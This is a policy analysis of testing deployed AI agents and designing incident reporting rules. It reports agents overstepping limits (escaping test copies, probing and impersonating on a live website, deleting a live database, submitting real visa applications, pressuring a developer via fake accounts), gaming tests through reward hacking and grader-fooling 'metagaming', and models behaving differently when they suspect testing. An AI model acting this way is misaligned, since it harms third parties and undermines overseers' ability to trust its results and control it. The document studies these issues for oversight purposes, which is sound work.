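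These incidents justify strict conditions for assessors, including isolated test environments and live monitoring, but they are not a reason to leave the work to developers, whose own tests led to the Hugging Face attack. Assessors can also work on a company's premises or on its monitored computers, as outsiders already do when they examine a firm's secrets before a merger. Newer techniques would let an assessor run tests without seeing the model's weights, but so far researchers have tried them only on small systems not in commercial use.

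Too few people are qualified to do independent assessments. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Large audit firms could hire such specialists as subcontractors, and universities could supply more. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for the developers, so strict rules on independence would make the shortage worse. If governments required deep audits of every developer at once, some auditors would probably do superficial work. It would be safer to start with the most capable developers and expand as the number of auditors grows.

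The worry about false assurance is well founded. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud but the auditor promises only reasonable confidence in the accounts. An AAL-1 audit provides even less assurance, because the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. A company could still advertise its product as "independently audited", and few customers would read what the audit excluded.

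Self-regulation can give false assurance too. Brundage and colleagues cite the example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify most of the aircraft itself, and 39% of the Boeing employees who did this work for the regulator reported undue pressure from management. The regulator's approval made the certification look more independent than it was.

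An audit's public summary should state the assurance level, exclusions and expiry date next to the conclusion. For an agent, it should also name the tools and permissions that the auditor tested, because a customer who later gives the agent access to a bank account is using a system that the auditor did not test.

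## How can outsiders test agents that are already in use?

An agent is a model plus everything its deployer has connected to it, and the deployer can change most of those connections in an afternoon. A good test result for the model is therefore weak evidence about the agent a business is running six months later. Outsiders can test an agent before its release, test the product again while customers are using it, or read samples of what it did for those customers. Rare but serious failures are hard to detect with any of these methods.

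### Why testing a model is not testing an agent

If PocketOS's access token had covered only the staging environment, the same model could have made the same decision without deleting any customer bookings. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes agent failures as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. Testing the model in a chat window could not have produced that result.

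An agent's failure rate also depends on the deployer's instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the basic instructions to 8.5% under the strictest warning, but four models cheated more often when warned. A deployer who rewrites an agent's instructions may therefore change its failure rate severalfold, and can't be sure whether it will rise or fall.

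Agents also respond to what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models, and counted an agent as cheating if it passed an automated check without properly doing the task. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time, with nothing in its memory, would have missed this effect.

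Some agents change without anyone reconfiguring them, by expanding their own memory and tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution" for what can go wrong when they do. Test results for such agents start to go out of date as soon as the agents begin work.

### Before release, in use and afterwards

| Method | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
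| Test before release | Early access from the developer, and copies of the services the agent will use | Tools, permissions and instructions that deployers add later |
| Repeated test of the live product | An account, money for many runs, and somewhere safe for the agent to act | Agents used only inside a company, and most customers' own set-ups |
| Review of real use | Logs from the developer or deployer, and protection for customers' private data | Sessions nobody recorded, and failures the reviewer does not recognise |

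Only testing before release can keep a dangerous agent from reaching any customers, but testers have to guess how customers will set it up. The methods are also new. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its counterparts abroad jointly tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks, they focused on how to run such tests rather than on the scores, because agent testing "remains nascent".

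An outsider may need little more than an ordinary account to test the live product. The tester can repeat the same tasks every month and after each update, and look for changes. But small changes are hard to detect. If an agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, 300 runs should produce an average of six failures instead of three, but an unchanged agent would also produce six or more about one time in twelve.

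Another drawback of testing through a company's own service is that the company receives the test questions in plain text, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out. The company could train on them, or recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. A team led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined has used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to try a method meant to keep the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. The trial is progress because Flash-Lite is a commercial product, but it is a small model and not an agent with access to a customer's files.

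Reviewers of real use don't have to guess what customers do, provided that someone has kept the logs. There are usually too many sessions for people to read, so reviewers have an AI monitor search them first. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a failure, and the monitor catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. In a million sessions, it would flag about 11,000, and only 1,000 of those would contain failures. People therefore have to check the flagged sessions, as NIST did when it searched old test records for cheating.

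Monitors also miss failures, so UK AISI treats the cheating rates from its own monitor as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting opportunities to cheat and using a program that reliably detects when an agent takes one. This works well in a test, but nobody can plant such opportunities throughout a customer's real work.

Outsiders without access to logs can still learn about agents from sources such as web scan records and users' complaints. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a web security service's scan records to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incidents then known. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified complaints from public posts. An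 AI model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, which means cheating on a task. The gap probably reflects what users notice, since an agent that does too much is easier to spot than one that fakes a passing test.

### How many runs does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

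1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, a tester has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 runs and about a 95% chance in 3,000.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a tester has seen no failures. If the tester treats anything less than 5% likely as implausible, the bound is found by setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

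| Runs | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 0.1% | Upper limit on the rate after a clean result (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.01% | 100 |

If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate might be zero, but the test can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. That may be good enough if the failure is a mistake in a draft email, but not if it is deleting a company's database.

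Many published tests are much smaller. Kouremetis's 1,518 audited runs work out to one for each combination of model, exercise and set of instructions. Under the basic instructions, one of the 22 models never cheated in its 23 runs. With so few runs, its true cheating rate on exercises like these could still be as high as about 12%.

Missed failures raise the upper limit on the failure rate further. If a reviewer recognises only 80% of failures, 3,000 runs with no failures found count as only 2,400, and the limit rises to 1,250 failures per million uses.

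Failures are not always independent either. The 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July tests came from only 10 of 122 runs, and most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate pieces of evidence. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When failures come in bursts, a short test can easily miss them and make the agent look safer than it is.

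Testers can set up the situation that provokes a rare failure instead of waiting for it to happen by chance. For instance, they can leave a powerful access token where the agent will find it. Suppose the agent uses the token in 20% of these tests, and a stray token is within reach in one of every 200 real tasks. Multiplying the two gives a failure rate of 0.1% in real use. About a hundred test runs are enough for a rough estimate of the 20%. But testers have to think of the situation, and they need logs of real use to learn how often it arises.

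### When a model recognises the test

This arithmetic assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. One reason to doubt this is that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.5's written reasoning often showed that it suspected it was being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes explicit "metagaming" in models' reasoning, including plans to fool the grader.

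Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other half are informative, so 3,000 clean runs count as 1,500, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 2,000 in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, a clean result sets no limit, however many runs the tester does. The tester usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognised.

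Experts can interpret the same results differently. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness was the cause, customers may see little of the improvement.

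Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. This would happen in an obvious test if the model behaves worse when it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 did when it uploaded its malicious package to PyPI.

More realistic tests should help. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has tried to predict its behaviour by simulating its deployment with about 1.3 million conversations. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the method could not predict behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026). An error of that size is tolerable for most decisions, but few outsiders have that many conversations to use. Reviews of real use largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests, although a model could still mistake a real task for a test.

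### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

The security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of outside tests, on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and the company keeps the test items private. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios.

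*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs the scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the mistake resembles the one in the PocketOS case.

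The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But the developer's name doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A business that switches to a cheaper or older model from the same company may get an agent with a very different cheating rate.

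Gray Swan gave every model the same tasks, so the large differences between models are useful to a buyer. The small differences are less useful, since GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% is too close to Astra's 0.8% to show that Astra is safer. Also, if a failure happens one time in ten, five repeats of a variant would miss it 59% of the time.

These figures don't measure how often agents fail in real use, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which cheating was possible, and nobody knows how often customers' tasks offer similar opportunities. Its tests also leave out the tools and permissions that individual businesses add. Other tests of cheating give quite different results. Every model in UK AISI's hacking tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and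 then took it anyway.

### What the Agent Incident Registry adds

Testers can search the Agent Incident Registry, which Enkrypt AI hosts, for situations they have overlooked. It contains 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. To build it, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates, and kept only events with a source they could retrieve and quote.

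Their main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. They count an event as harm only if a real party suffered a consequence, which was true of 81 records (24%). Most of the others are demonstrations by researchers or weaknesses that someone reported before an attacker used them. For instance, they count EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, but they count the incident in which Replit's agent deleted data as harm.

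Researchers can publish dozens of demonstrations without anyone having come to harm, so separating demonstrations from actual harm prevents some serious misreadings. Even then, the 24% share of records that show harm is not the chance that an agent does harm. The share depends on which sources are included, and it rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records. Harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents and only 8% of those on simple assistants, but this comparison can't show that autonomy causes harm, because researchers' demonstrations make up far more of the assistant records.

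The most useful finding for testers is that agents often do harm without an attacker. The full registry has 92 failures with no attacker, including some involving physical machines, and 87 of them did real harm. Among the main records, 34 of the 81 harmful events had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared this with InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents. All of its 1,054 cases involve an attacker who hides instructions in something the agent reads, so an agent could pass every one and still delete a database by mistake.

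This is a gap in one kind of test, and Gray Swan's scenarios already cover some of it. A tester could cover more without adding any hostile text, by varying the agent's workload and permissions or by interrupting a task halfway. The registry is less help with the details because it doesn't record agents' tool privileges, and for 390 of the 487 events the sources do not report whether a safeguard held.

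Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it gains if agents look dangerous. Their strict definition of harm works against that interest, since it excludes three-quarters of the main records. However, the second reviewer who checked the labels could see the first reviewer's decisions, and a planned correction process independent of the employer was not yet running. The distinction between harm and demonstration is sound regardless of who proposed it, but another group should recode a sample before anyone relies heavily on the totals.

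### Tests that affect strangers

In October 2026 the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data and benchmarks on AI. They probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated Epoch staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents accessed no private data.

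Trajectory Labs redirected the agents to a local copy of the site, but twice they worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, adds that Trajectory admitted in its own account to a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Trajectory and Epoch both published their reports on 13 November. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, get informed consent before a test, actively monitor it, and report it fully afterwards.

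These demands are modest, but other outside tests in 2026 would have failed to meet them. In UK AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer, who had not agreed to take part, to approve malicious code. The institute correctly stresses that the overwhelming majority of its runs went as intended, but that is little comfort to the developer. A tester that does thousands of runs to find rare failures should expect to cause some.

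Consent protects only people the tester expects to affect. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company normally checks that the names it invents for test targets don't belong to anyone real, but it missed one match because the domain was not widely known. Irregular could not have asked permission from a company it did not know existed, so only monitoring or a closed network could have prevented the harm. In *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*, Robinson (2026) warns against treating the summer's test incidents as a single problem, because they involved different failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and test design.

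Active monitoring means someone who can stop the test is watching it at all times, with a named substitute for illness and holidays. This makes long tests expensive, especially when finding rare failures takes many runs. Evaluators could do most runs in closed environments and closely supervise a smaller number of realistic ones.

Closed environments also have a drawback, since Trajectory's agents could tell a copy from the real site. One compromise would be to test on real systems whose owners have agreed to the test, have backups and are watching, while blocking the agent's access to the rest of the internet. The agent's actions would then have real consequences, but only for people who had accepted the risk.

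## What should be reported, and what should a report contain?

Trajectory Labs published an account of its agents' attempts to break into Epoch AI's website, even though the agents had reached no private data. A rule requiring reports only of actual harm would not have covered those attempts. Anyone designing a reporting duty has to decide how serious an event must be before a company has to report it, and what the report must contain for others to learn from it.

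### Where to draw the line

A reporting threshold is the level of harm or risk above which a company must report. The threshold can be serious harm, any actual harm, an agent going beyond the limits set for it, or a near miss, where an incident was foreseeable but did not happen. The table applies these four thresholds to three incidents from 2026 and one invented case.

| Event | Serious harm only | Any actual harm | Loss of control, even without harm | Near misses too |
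|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Not under California's rule, according to state officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent deletes PocketOS's live database | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model submits 20 visa applications | No | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| An agent finds a powerful access token, then stops to ask (invented) | No | No | No | Probably |

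The California officials' view comes from *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Yet the public learned more from that attack about how agents behave in groups than from any other incident of the year. The damage an agent does depends partly on luck and on other people's defences, so it is a poor guide to how much people can learn from an incident.

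Thresholds based on harm have a practical advantage, because a victim can usually confirm what happened. To recognise a loss of control, someone has to know what the agent's limits were. A company that set its agents few limits would have few such incidents to report, however badly the agents behaved.

There is also no agreement on which incidents count as emergencies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a July 2025 report from the US research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold in companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

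### The US guidance of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA chose loss of control as their main category. Their ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also suit deployers.

They define a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits or oversight, whether during development, testing or ordinary use. The limits can be explicit or implicit, so a company can't avoid the category just by writing vague instructions. However, people can disagree about what was implied. For example, Anthropic had not told its model to stay away from web forms before the model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

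The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, but an agent can also exceed its limits without hacking anything, for example by moving machinery, contacting strangers or, as OpenAI's Operator reportedly did, spending money.

The agencies' definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, whether through planted text or hidden weaknesses built into the model. This exclusion is reasonable because a hijacked agent needs different repairs from one that overreaches on its own. But a company may not know for weeks whether an attacker was involved, so a reporting rule that borrowed this definition should let companies report an incident before classifying it.

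The word "significant" causes more trouble. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they leave work on incident severity scores for the future, so two companies could reasonably treat the same event differently. In a press release four days after the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", a condition the guidance doesn't include. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of one of its internal services. That clearly meets the guidance's definition, but a company citing the press release could argue that it had no real-world impact. The difference is probably due to loose drafting, but the agencies should correct it before anyone relies on it.

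According to Hoefer, the agencies want companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and write an after-action report. They also want companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with. Such logs are a sensible precaution against agents as well as employees, since an agent with administrator access might be able to edit the record of its own actions.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the agencies' recommendations the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing test environments. The guidance does not specify who should keep which records. NIST held a workshop on incidents in May, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists collecting evidence and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

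### Finding the cause

A report should explain why an incident happened as well as what the agent did, because a description alone won't help much to prevent a repeat. Ezell and colleagues offer the most complete scheme for finding the causes. They borrow from aviation, where crash investigators trace a pilot's mistake back to the conditions, supervision and company decisions that made it likely.

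Their three types of cause are *system factors* (how people built the agent), *contextual factors* (the task and its surroundings) and *cognitive errors* (how the agent handled the task). The table breaks down each type and lists the records that could reveal it.

| Factor | What can go wrong | Useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System: training data and feedback | People reward agreeable answers over correct ones | Training documentation; access to the model |
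| System: learning methods | Training for one behaviour strengthens an unwanted one | History of changes to the model; access to earlier versions |
| System: system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | The agent gets too little information about its role | The exact prompt in force at the time |
| System: scaffolding | A scanner fails to spot malicious instructions in a tool | Scaffolding code and version |
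| Context: task | The request is vague, conflicts with another goal or comes with too small a budget | The user's prompts |
| Context: tools | A tool is faulty, unavailable or more powerful than the task needs | Permissions, error messages and the tool's state |
| Context: information | The agent can't reach what it needs, or reads something false or planted | Copies of what the agent read |
| Cognitive error | The agent overlooks or misunderstands something, chooses badly or carries out its choice wrongly | Written reasoning and actions, in order |

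Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and usually have earlier causes. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that makes an agent send a user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is a system factor. The developer could improve the filter and the deployer could block the page, but neither would learn this from a report that recorded only that the agent leaked data.

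The categories sometimes overlap. For example, the reward an agent receives in training is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a factor in whichever category best helps identify a remedy.

Some causes are hard to establish even with full records. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI had all the records, but it could say only that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. Logs can show that an agent misread an instruction, but finding out whether training made the misreading likely may take experiments on the model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run such experiments.

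Ezell and colleagues also separate what a report should include from what companies should keep and hand over if an investigator asks. This makes detailed reporting more practical, because a regulator can receive a short report on every incident without receiving every customer's emails and files.

### Attacks on agents, and on the reports

Ezell and colleagues' scheme mostly suits cases in which the agent itself goes wrong. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ask what a report needs when someone has attacked the agent. Two of them edited contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. The experts commented only on their own fields and did not necessarily endorse the rest, so the paper offers informed suggestions, not an agreed standard.

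They would have a report describe the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident, because an attack on an agent can unfold over many steps that look harmless one at a time. They add three things to Ezell and colleagues' list:

- everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, which could reveal that someone had tampered with it;
- which agent or person delegated each task, and where the work passed from a trusted system to a less trusted one, which could show where a breach began;
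- how the agents in a group were connected and what they sent one another, since some threats arise only from the group.

They also want reports to cover how much autonomy the agent had and how much it could have had. They were thinking of incidents involving attackers, but most of this information would be just as useful for incidents without one. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, relied heavily on messages between agents.

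Collecting all this is hard. Several systems may run at once with clocks that are out of sync, and even a small difference can make it look as if an agent acted before it received an instruction. What to collect also depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the agent's memory and the exact versions of its tools, whereas a court needs proof that nobody has altered the record. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which of these purposes incident reporting should serve.

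The experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. Both risks grow with the detail in the reports. A full account of an agent's memory and permissions could contain passwords and trade secrets, and thousands of such accounts in one database would be very valuable to a thief. An attacker could also flood the system with false reports. If the agency used AI to sort reports, a malicious instruction quoted in one might hijack the AI. Agencies should therefore treat the text of every report as untrusted, and companies should remove working passwords before they file.

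Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have described far more attacks on AI than anyone has documented in real operations, because criminals still find phishing and stolen passwords cheaper and more reliable. So it would be a mistake to design a reporting form mainly around attacks known only from research.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI examined gaps in existing US state and EU reporting rules. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's rules did not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they had learned. The table pairs GovAI's recommendations with supporting evidence from 2026.

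| Recommendation | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had several warnings in the weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face, Medicare and visa incidents all happened there |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood Research could investigate only by invitation and on OpenAI's terms |
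| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions | The Philadelphia police had no reason to think an AI had written their tip |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Some customers' agreements leave no logs at all |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | A candid report could help someone who later sues the company |
| Require plans for repairs, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | One fault in Irregular's tests affected several developers |

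The case for covering training and testing is the strongest, since a rule limited to products on sale would have missed most of the year's known incidents. The recommendation on investigations is harder to apply, because whoever decides what is "sufficiently serious" needs information that perhaps only the company has. A regulator could begin with a short fact-finding inquiry and order a full investigation if the evidence justified it.

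Most of the recommendations deal with what happens after someone notices an incident. Anthropic couldn't have reported its model's first visa application in May, because the company apparently didn't know about it. A reporting duty would work much better alongside a duty to monitor agents, or at least to search old logs regularly.

### How long to keep logs

A company can delete its customers' logs before anyone discovers an incident. OpenAI took weeks to document its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, and at least four months passed between Anthropic's first visa application and October, when the public learned of it. Both companies still had the records because the agents were running in their own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same things under a 30-day retention limit like Anthropic's 2025 default, the logs might have been deleted by then.

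The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though recent amendments postpone this requirement until at least December 2027. Six months would have been enough for both incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it might not be enough for an attack that gradually plants false information in an agent's memory. They also note that the Act doesn't specify that logs must include tool calls, memory changes or delegated tasks, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still be unable to explain what its agent did.

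US companies now have another reason to keep records. On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* that the memo creates no new legal duty and requires no particular method of record-keeping. But prosecutors are specifically to ask whether a company can justify zero data retention, in which an AI provider stores no prompts or outputs.

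A hospital may have good reasons not to leave patients' details on an AI provider's servers. It could keep the logs itself, in encrypted form, which would protect patients and still allow an investigation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that any organisation running agents pull its existing logs and check whether they show the agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and anything it left behind. This check can reveal gaps before an incident happens.

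### Whose agent was it?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance does too little to protect victims. The agencies advise companies to contact affected parties and accept reports from them, but a victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the damage can't tell which company to contact.

Victims sometimes have enough evidence of their own to trace an incident to its source. Hugging Face, for example, found the address of an OpenAI server in its logs. More often, an address leads only to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers and won't identify one of them without a legal order.

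An agent can also prove where it came from by signing its requests, as ChatGPT Agent does. The company holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody else can produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key, whereas any program can falsely label itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. A signed request could also include a random session number, which would mean nothing to the website but would let the company find that session's log. Using a new number for each session would stop websites from using it to track people.

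If the browser in Anthropic's test had signed its requests, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false tip within minutes of becoming suspicious. But signatures work better for clumsy agents than for the most dangerous ones. They would have helped Hugging Face much less, because an agent that breaks into a server and runs its own code there no longer uses the browser that adds the signature.

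For those, the remaining option is to search the developers' records. The victim supplies the times, addresses and any text or files the agent left, and each developer looks for a match in its logs. This would work only if developers keep the logs and someone can ask all of them at once, because a small business can't be expected to write to every AI company.

Even the right developer may have only part of the information. *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, a guide from the law firm Bristows, warns that it is difficult even to establish what happened when several suppliers each provide part of an agent. A report on the PocketOS deletion, for example, would have had to cover all four companies involved.

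### A model report: the visa applications

The table shows how much of a report on Anthropic's visa applications an outsider could complete using the accounts by Hoefer and EconoTimes. "Unknown" marks whatever those accounts leave open. Anthropic could probably supply most of the missing information.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | A model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. |
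| When | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August. Exact dates: unknown. |
| Developer and deployer | Anthropic, in both roles. Other companies involved: unknown. |
| Affected party | The US State Department. Whether the applications used real people's details: unknown. |
| Model | An Anthropic model. Exact version: unknown. |
| Tools and permissions | Access to live websites and the ability to submit forms. Other tools and restrictions: unknown. |
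| Memory and other agents | Unknown. |
| Instructions | To complete the practice form. Whether they ruled out using the real one: unknown. |
| Human approval | Unknown. |
| The agent's reasoning | Unknown. |
| Harm | None known. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Staff time lost: unknown. |
| Discovery | By Anthropic, in October at the latest. Exact date: unknown. |
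| Notification | Anthropic told the government, in October at the latest. Exact date: unknown. |
| Type of event | Probably a control incident under the US guidance; at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions. |
| Likely causes | The practice form failed, and the model could reach the real one. Any contribution from training: unknown. |
| Repairs | Anthropic revised its evaluations. Whether anyone outside has checked the changes: unknown. |
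| Records | Anthropic kept enough to find the applications later. How long it will keep them: unknown. |

The most important missing information is probably the agent's reasoning, because the public facts fit three explanations. If the model mistook the real form for the practice one, a clear label and a closed network might solve the problem. If it knew the form was real and submitted it anyway, Anthropic has a training problem that could reappear in any task where the permitted route fails. If the instructions said only to complete a visa form, much of the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

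The dates matter too, because the application in May was a warning of the 19 that followed. It did no known harm, and many reporting rules would have ignored it. If someone at Anthropic had spotted it and written even half of this report, the company might have fixed the test before August.

### A low threshold or a high one?

A low reporting threshold gives investigators more to learn from. A single dramatic accident can't show which safeguards fail repeatedly or which alarming events almost never lead to harm, but Hoefer argues that investigators could see both with enough reports.

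Including near misses could produce too many reports. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading companies think agents may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times over the summer of 2026. A government office could handle a few thousand reports. But if customers gave agents ten million tasks a day and one in 10,000 ended in a near miss, there would be 1,000 reports a day, and a warning like the ones OpenAI received before the Hugging Face attack could easily get lost among them.

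A low reporting threshold would also give governments more private information, since an agent's logs may include the messages and documents of people who have never heard of the incident. It might discourage careful monitoring as well, because the companies that do it would have the most to report and could look the most dangerous.

A high reporting threshold would avoid most of these problems, because there would be few reports and each could be investigated properly. But the evidence from 2026 suggests it would miss too much. Most of that year's test incidents caused little documented lasting damage, yet they revealed faults in monitoring, test design and the models themselves.

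The best compromise is probably to use different thresholds for different companies and events. Leading developers have the staff and logs to report every control incident, including those in training and testing. They should report quickly whenever an agent reaches someone else's systems. They could report near misses in a regular summary, with counts and a few examples, and keep the full logs in case an investigator asks for them. A small deployer such as PocketOS can't be expected to monitor near misses, so it should be required to report only real harm, though it could choose to report more.

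Developers should also be able to group events that have the same cause. Anthropic's 19 applications in August would then need only one report, which would state that there were 19.

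## Which laws and agreements require outside assessment or incident reports?

Few laws require outside assessment or incident reports, and most of the incidents of 2026 fell below those laws' thresholds. As of December 2026, the main laws in force in Europe and the United States are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Illinois goes furthest on outside assessment by requiring yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028. China also requires incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI.

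### Five reporting duties compared

The American columns in the table follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

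The EU columns cover two separate duties under the AI Act. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, including some tools for hiring staff or deciding who gets essential services.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Largely postponed in practice to December 2027 and August 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Pending: 1 January 2027 | Pending: reports from 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
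| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
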